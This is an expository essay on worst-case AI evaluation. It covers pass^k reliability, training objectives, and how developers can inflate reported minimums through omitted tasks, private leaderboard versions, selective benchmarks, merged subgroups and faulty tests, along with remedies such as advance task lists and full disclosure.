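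Repeating an identical task tests for only one kind of unreliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that τ-bench doesn't alter its tasks or make tools fail, and adds tests that do each of these. Rabanser and colleagues also reword instructions, change date formats and simulate faults such as tools that time out. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly during two years of gains in accuracy.

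That finding uses a different definition of consistency from pass^k, so it doesn't mean that pass^k has barely risen. For a task with success rate p, its measure is (2p − 1)², which is highest when an agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improved from 10% to 90% on every task would stay at 0.64 on this measure, while its pass^4 would rise from 0.01% to 65.6%. *SEATauBench* measures robustness as the ratio of pass^k to pass@1, which also separates consistency from ability. An agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others gets a perfect ratio of 1.

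### Reasoning longer and training for consistency

Letting a model reason for longer improves its worst-case performance mainly on text. Kelly and colleagues found far smaller gains in visual perception, where most of the remaining errors are. If a model has misread an image, further reasoning may build on the mistake.

Taking a majority vote over several answers has a similar limit. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers would be right 99.7% of the time. But on a question that the model gets right only 30% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 22%. Because errors are concentrated on certain questions, voting helps a model less than you would expect from its overall accuracy.

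It is unclear whether anyone has trained a language model directly on pass^k. *CAST* (2026) trains agents to use tools reliably in long tasks and evaluates them with pass^k. Work on training with several attempts has tended to reward the best one. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains models on the highest reward among k attempts at a coding problem. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) starts from a general objective that allows any score for a set of k answers, and so could include pass^k, but then concentrates on pass@k.

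For a single question, all these objectives favour making a correct answer more likely, but they weight questions differently. If p is the chance of a correct answer, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase, and pass^k by kp^(k − 1) times that increase. The table gives these weights for k = 4.

| Current success rate | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
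| 10% | 1 | 2.92 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.004 | 2.92 |

Training on pass@4 concentrates on questions the model usually gets wrong. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can lower pass@1 through negative transfer between questions.

Training on pass^4 would instead concentrate on questions the model has nearly mastered. Raising one task from 90% to 95% would add more than twice as much to the total as raising another from 10% to 50%. Although pass^k requires every attempt at a task to succeed, it would give a developer little reason to work on the weakest tasks, unlike the worst-task objective in Multi-Task GRPO.

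A model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its answers are right, which is usually the case for questions it has nearly mastered. If it is right 97% of the time and writes four answers, all four are right 88.5% of the time. Writing more answers would catch more mistakes, but it would take 23 to have an even chance of seeing one.

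## Raising the minimum by hiding weak areas

A worst-case score depends on which results are included, and the system's developer often chooses them. Annotators can distort the minimum by exaggerating their dissatisfaction, but a developer can distort it just by leaving out a result. If a system scores 90, 85, 80 and 40 on four tasks, omitting the fourth raises the minimum from 40 to 80.

| What the developer reports | Scores | Mean | Minimum |
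|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 90, 85, 80, 40 | 73.75 | 40 |
| The fourth task dropped | 90, 85, 80 | 85 | 80 |
| The first and fourth tasks merged | 65, 85, 80 | 76.67 | 65 |

The system can also raise its minimum by declining to answer some questions. Suppose the fourth task has 100 questions, and the system answers only the 20 it is most confident about and gets 18 right. If the evaluator marks only the answers given, the score on that task rises from 40 to 90, and the minimum rises to 80. If the evaluator counts unanswered questions as wrong, the score falls to 18, which is harsh on a system that abstains when it is unsure. Publishing the share of questions answered alongside the accuracy lets readers judge the result.

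A developer can also raise the minimum by changing the baseline against which scores are measured. If experts average 80 on the fourth task and laypeople average 40, the system's score of 40 is 50% of the expert average but 100% of the lay average. Readers can correct for this if the developer also publishes the raw scores.

### Easy and duplicate tasks

A developer can raise an average by adding tasks the system does well on. If the system scores 90 on each of three near-copies of the first task, adding them to the benchmark raises its mean from 73.75 to 80.7. The minimum stays at 40, because adding a task can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged.

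However, a developer can still add a task to lower a rival's minimum. Suppose the rival scores 70 on all four tasks, and the developer's system has a minimum of 40. If the developer adds a fifth task on which the rival scores 30 and the developer's system scores 45, the developer's system moves ahead, with a minimum of 40 to the rival's 30.

Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, describe the same property in a method that compares language models by people's votes. A maximal lottery picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no rival wins more than half of its comparisons with the chosen model on average. Their robust version maximises the win rate in the group of users where the lottery does worst. Merging groups can raise this guaranteed win rate, but adding groups can't. They tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website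 where people compare two anonymous answers. On the pooled votes, the ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which no rival beat more than half the time. When the researchers split the votes into four groups by language, that choice left a significant gap in some languages, and a mixture of four models had a higher win rate in its worst group.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a way to make an average insensitive to duplicate tasks. Their method, Nash averaging, is a game in which one player picks a mixture of agents to get a high score and the other picks task weights to make that score low. Suppose there are two agents:

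| Agent | Maths | Coding | Mean | Mean with maths counted twice | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 56.7 |
| Y | 40 | 70 | 55 | 50 | 56.7 |

The second player gives maths a weight of 4/9 and coding 5/9, which makes the agents tie. If the benchmark contains two copies of the maths task, that player splits the 4/9 between them and the agents still tie. Scoring each agent by its own worst task would instead put Y ahead by 40 to 30.

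Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with a human player counted as one of the agents. The human tied for first place. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the suite contained too many games that suited the agents of the time. Two years later, Agent57 passed the human baseline on every game.

The task weights depend on which agents take part, and a small change in the scores can change the weights abruptly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that ignoring duplicates leaves evaluators no way to give important tasks more weight. It adds that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when data on many more are available. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, extended to tasks. Khalaf and colleagues' guarantee about duplicates covers near-copies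 of a model but not of a task.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million of its comparisons and found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

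Testing several versions helps even if they are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

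LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, and said that a simulated gain of over 100 points depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. They said any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

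New votes correct for luck, but not for selection among versions that really differ. They can confirm that the chosen version pleases Arena's voters, but not that it is better at anything else. LMArena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best model this way. Simon Willison, a blogger, was disappointed that Arena's first reply had not addressed developers' ability to withhold their other versions' scores, which would help people judge how well the developers were doing.

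Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before a model's lead lost statistical support. Versions of the same model often make the same mistakes, so trying several gives a developer fewer chances of a lucky score than the same number of independent attempts would. In the paper's example scenarios, trying 27 versions was equivalent to making between 5 and 19 independent attempts.

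They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed benchmarks. The third-placed model's lead over the next one would lose support if its developer had picked the best of three or more versions. But 391 of the 394 leads between neighbouring models lacked support even if no developer had hidden any versions. Neighbours in such a long ranking will inevitably be close, so we can infer little from this about larger gaps.

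### Choosing which benchmarks to report

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing datasets. They compared 13 forecasting methods on a varied collection of datasets, then looked for small subsets that favoured each method. With four datasets, a typical number for papers in the field, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. The top-three figure was still 77% with six datasets.

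*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more extreme example. It proposes a deliberately foolish method for comparing time series, which throws away the first quarter of each one. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets picked to make it look good, so even a worst-case comparison across them would have favoured it.

These studies show what selective reporting could achieve, but not how often it happens. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most common, the AIME 2025 maths competition, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. Readers who compared models by their lowest published scores would therefore usually be comparing minimums taken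 over different sets of tasks.

The developers also disagreed about what the benchmarks measured. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding benchmark, and others listed it under reasoning or agents. These labels matter if readers compare category averages. Suppose a system scores 40 on its only coding test and 90, 85 and 80 on three reasoning tests. Moving the coding test into the reasoning category raises the lowest category average from 40 to 73.75.

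Baack and colleagues' data don't show which results developers withheld. Some low scores may appear in longer technical documents, which the study excluded. Developers of different products also have legitimate reasons to use different tests.

Attempts to measure the effect of selective reporting have been inconclusive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported and ten they had not. The two sets of estimates did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but a comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect, and an overall estimate could hide one weak area. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a standard statistical correction for selective samples to public tables of results. The correction broke down in 8 of 13 cases, and some of the other estimates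 pointed in opposite directions. The correction requires a factor that affects whether researchers report a result but not the result itself, and the tables contained none.

Selection can also happen within a benchmark. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most of the models' reported scores were above the median score across a range of plausible prompts. This need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

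### Fairness gerrymandering

Merging can hide a badly served group of people as easily as a weak task. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that makes positive decisions about black men and white women, and about nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the rates of positive decisions are:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
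|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White people | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The lowest rate is 50% if an auditor checks race and sex separately, but 0% if the auditor checks them together. Kearns and colleagues found similar problems when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up showed that common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes while treating some groups defined by combinations of attributes very unequally.

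Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding violations is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup. In practice, an auditor can train a second model to find the subgroup with the largest violation. Their method alternates between this search and adjusting the classifier, much as group DRO alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model. On community crime data, the method approximately equalised false positive rates across a large family of subgroups, and the classifiers remained useful.

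A classifier that makes mistakes cannot perform well on every possible subgroup, because the people it misclassifies form a subgroup with zero accuracy. An auditor therefore has to limit which subgroups to check, for example to those with simple definitions based on protected attributes.

### Noise in the lowest score

Dividing people or tasks more finely can also make a system appear to have weaknesses it doesn't have. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and an evaluator tests it on 100 items per group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The lowest of the ten measurements will be, on average, about 1.54 standard errors, or 6 percentage points, below the true value.

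| Groups | Items per group | True minimum | Expected measured minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80% | 74% |
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 80% | 78% |

The published score would therefore look the same whether merging the ten groups removed noise or hid a real weakness. Private testing makes the score even harder to interpret. If the developer privately tested 27 identical copies of the system, each on fresh items, and reported the copy with the highest minimum, that minimum would typically be about 78%.

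Small benchmarks add the most noise to a combined score. Yang and Chen examined a score that gave equal weight to GSM8K (1,319 maths questions) and MMLU (14,042 questions on many subjects). In one family of models, GSM8K accounted for 91% of the score's sampling variance. A small benchmark is also more likely to produce the lowest score by chance, because its score is noisier.

One solution is to find the worst group using half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half. If ten groups all have a true accuracy of 80%, the second measurement will average 80%. If their true accuracies differ, the group that scores lowest on the first half may not be the worst one, so the estimate will tend to be slightly too high.

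### Broken tests

A faulty test can also determine the minimum. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level questions on a broad range of subjects. Baack and colleagues report that in July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. If all those answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 71% on these questions. That could easily be its lowest score on any benchmark, and no real improvement in the system would raise it. Yet more than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse's review.

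Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from hiding failures. Even an honest developer can bias the score by checking only the questions the system got wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a system can really solve 70% of them. Ten questions are faulty because every answer is marked wrong, another ten because every answer is marked right, and the remaining 80 are graded correctly.

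| Problems removed | Correct | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 100 | 66% |
| Those that reject every answer | 66 | 90 | 73% |
| All faulty problems | 56 | 80 | 70% |

Checking only the failed problems finds the ten that reject every answer but misses any that accept wrong answers, so removing those ten makes the score too high. Yao and colleagues checked τ-bench tasks with low success rates, and could likewise have missed tasks that accept wrong answers.

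An audit of every problem by someone other than the developer would avoid this bias. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects benchmarks for auditing partly from the release reports of five developers. The benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing software. Whoever removes problems from a test should rescore every system on the shorter version and publish the old and new scores together.

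### Making weak areas harder to hide

Fixing the list of tasks in advance stops a developer from dropping one after seeing the result. The developer has to publish the list before testing, or outsiders can't tell when it was chosen. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly urges developers who test for dangerous knowledge to state publicly beforehand what kind of results would indicate a substantial increase in risk. However, fixed lists become outdated, and developers can train for them. A good compromise might be to make adding tasks easy and removing them difficult, since additions can't raise a minimum.

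Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train on them, but it doesn't stop a developer from withholding a low score. The questions may not stay secret for long. According to Singh and colleagues, developers who run their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt the site sends them. Outsiders also have a harder time checking secret questions for faults.

Outside testers can run the tasks that a developer would prefer to skip. However, Chatbot Arena was an outside tester, and developers could still choose which versions to make public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the documents developers publish with their models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods.

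Setting a minimum group size reduces noise, but the minimum may need to be large. At an accuracy of 80%, a standard error of one percentage point requires 1,600 items per group. Groups below the minimum disappear from the score, as they would if the developer had merged them with larger ones. Listing them as too small to measure at least lets readers know that they exist.

Disclosing omitted results is probably the most useful remedy for a worst-case score. If a developer reports 19 tasks and withholds a twentieth, the missing score can change the average by at most 5 points on a 100-point scale, but it could reduce the minimum to zero. A reported minimum is therefore only an upper limit until readers know what is missing. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once,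 for example to three. LMArena says its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

Current reporting falls well short of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but that benchmarking for responsible AI, which includes safety and fairness, is not keeping up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the same report's finding that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 over the index's last two releases.
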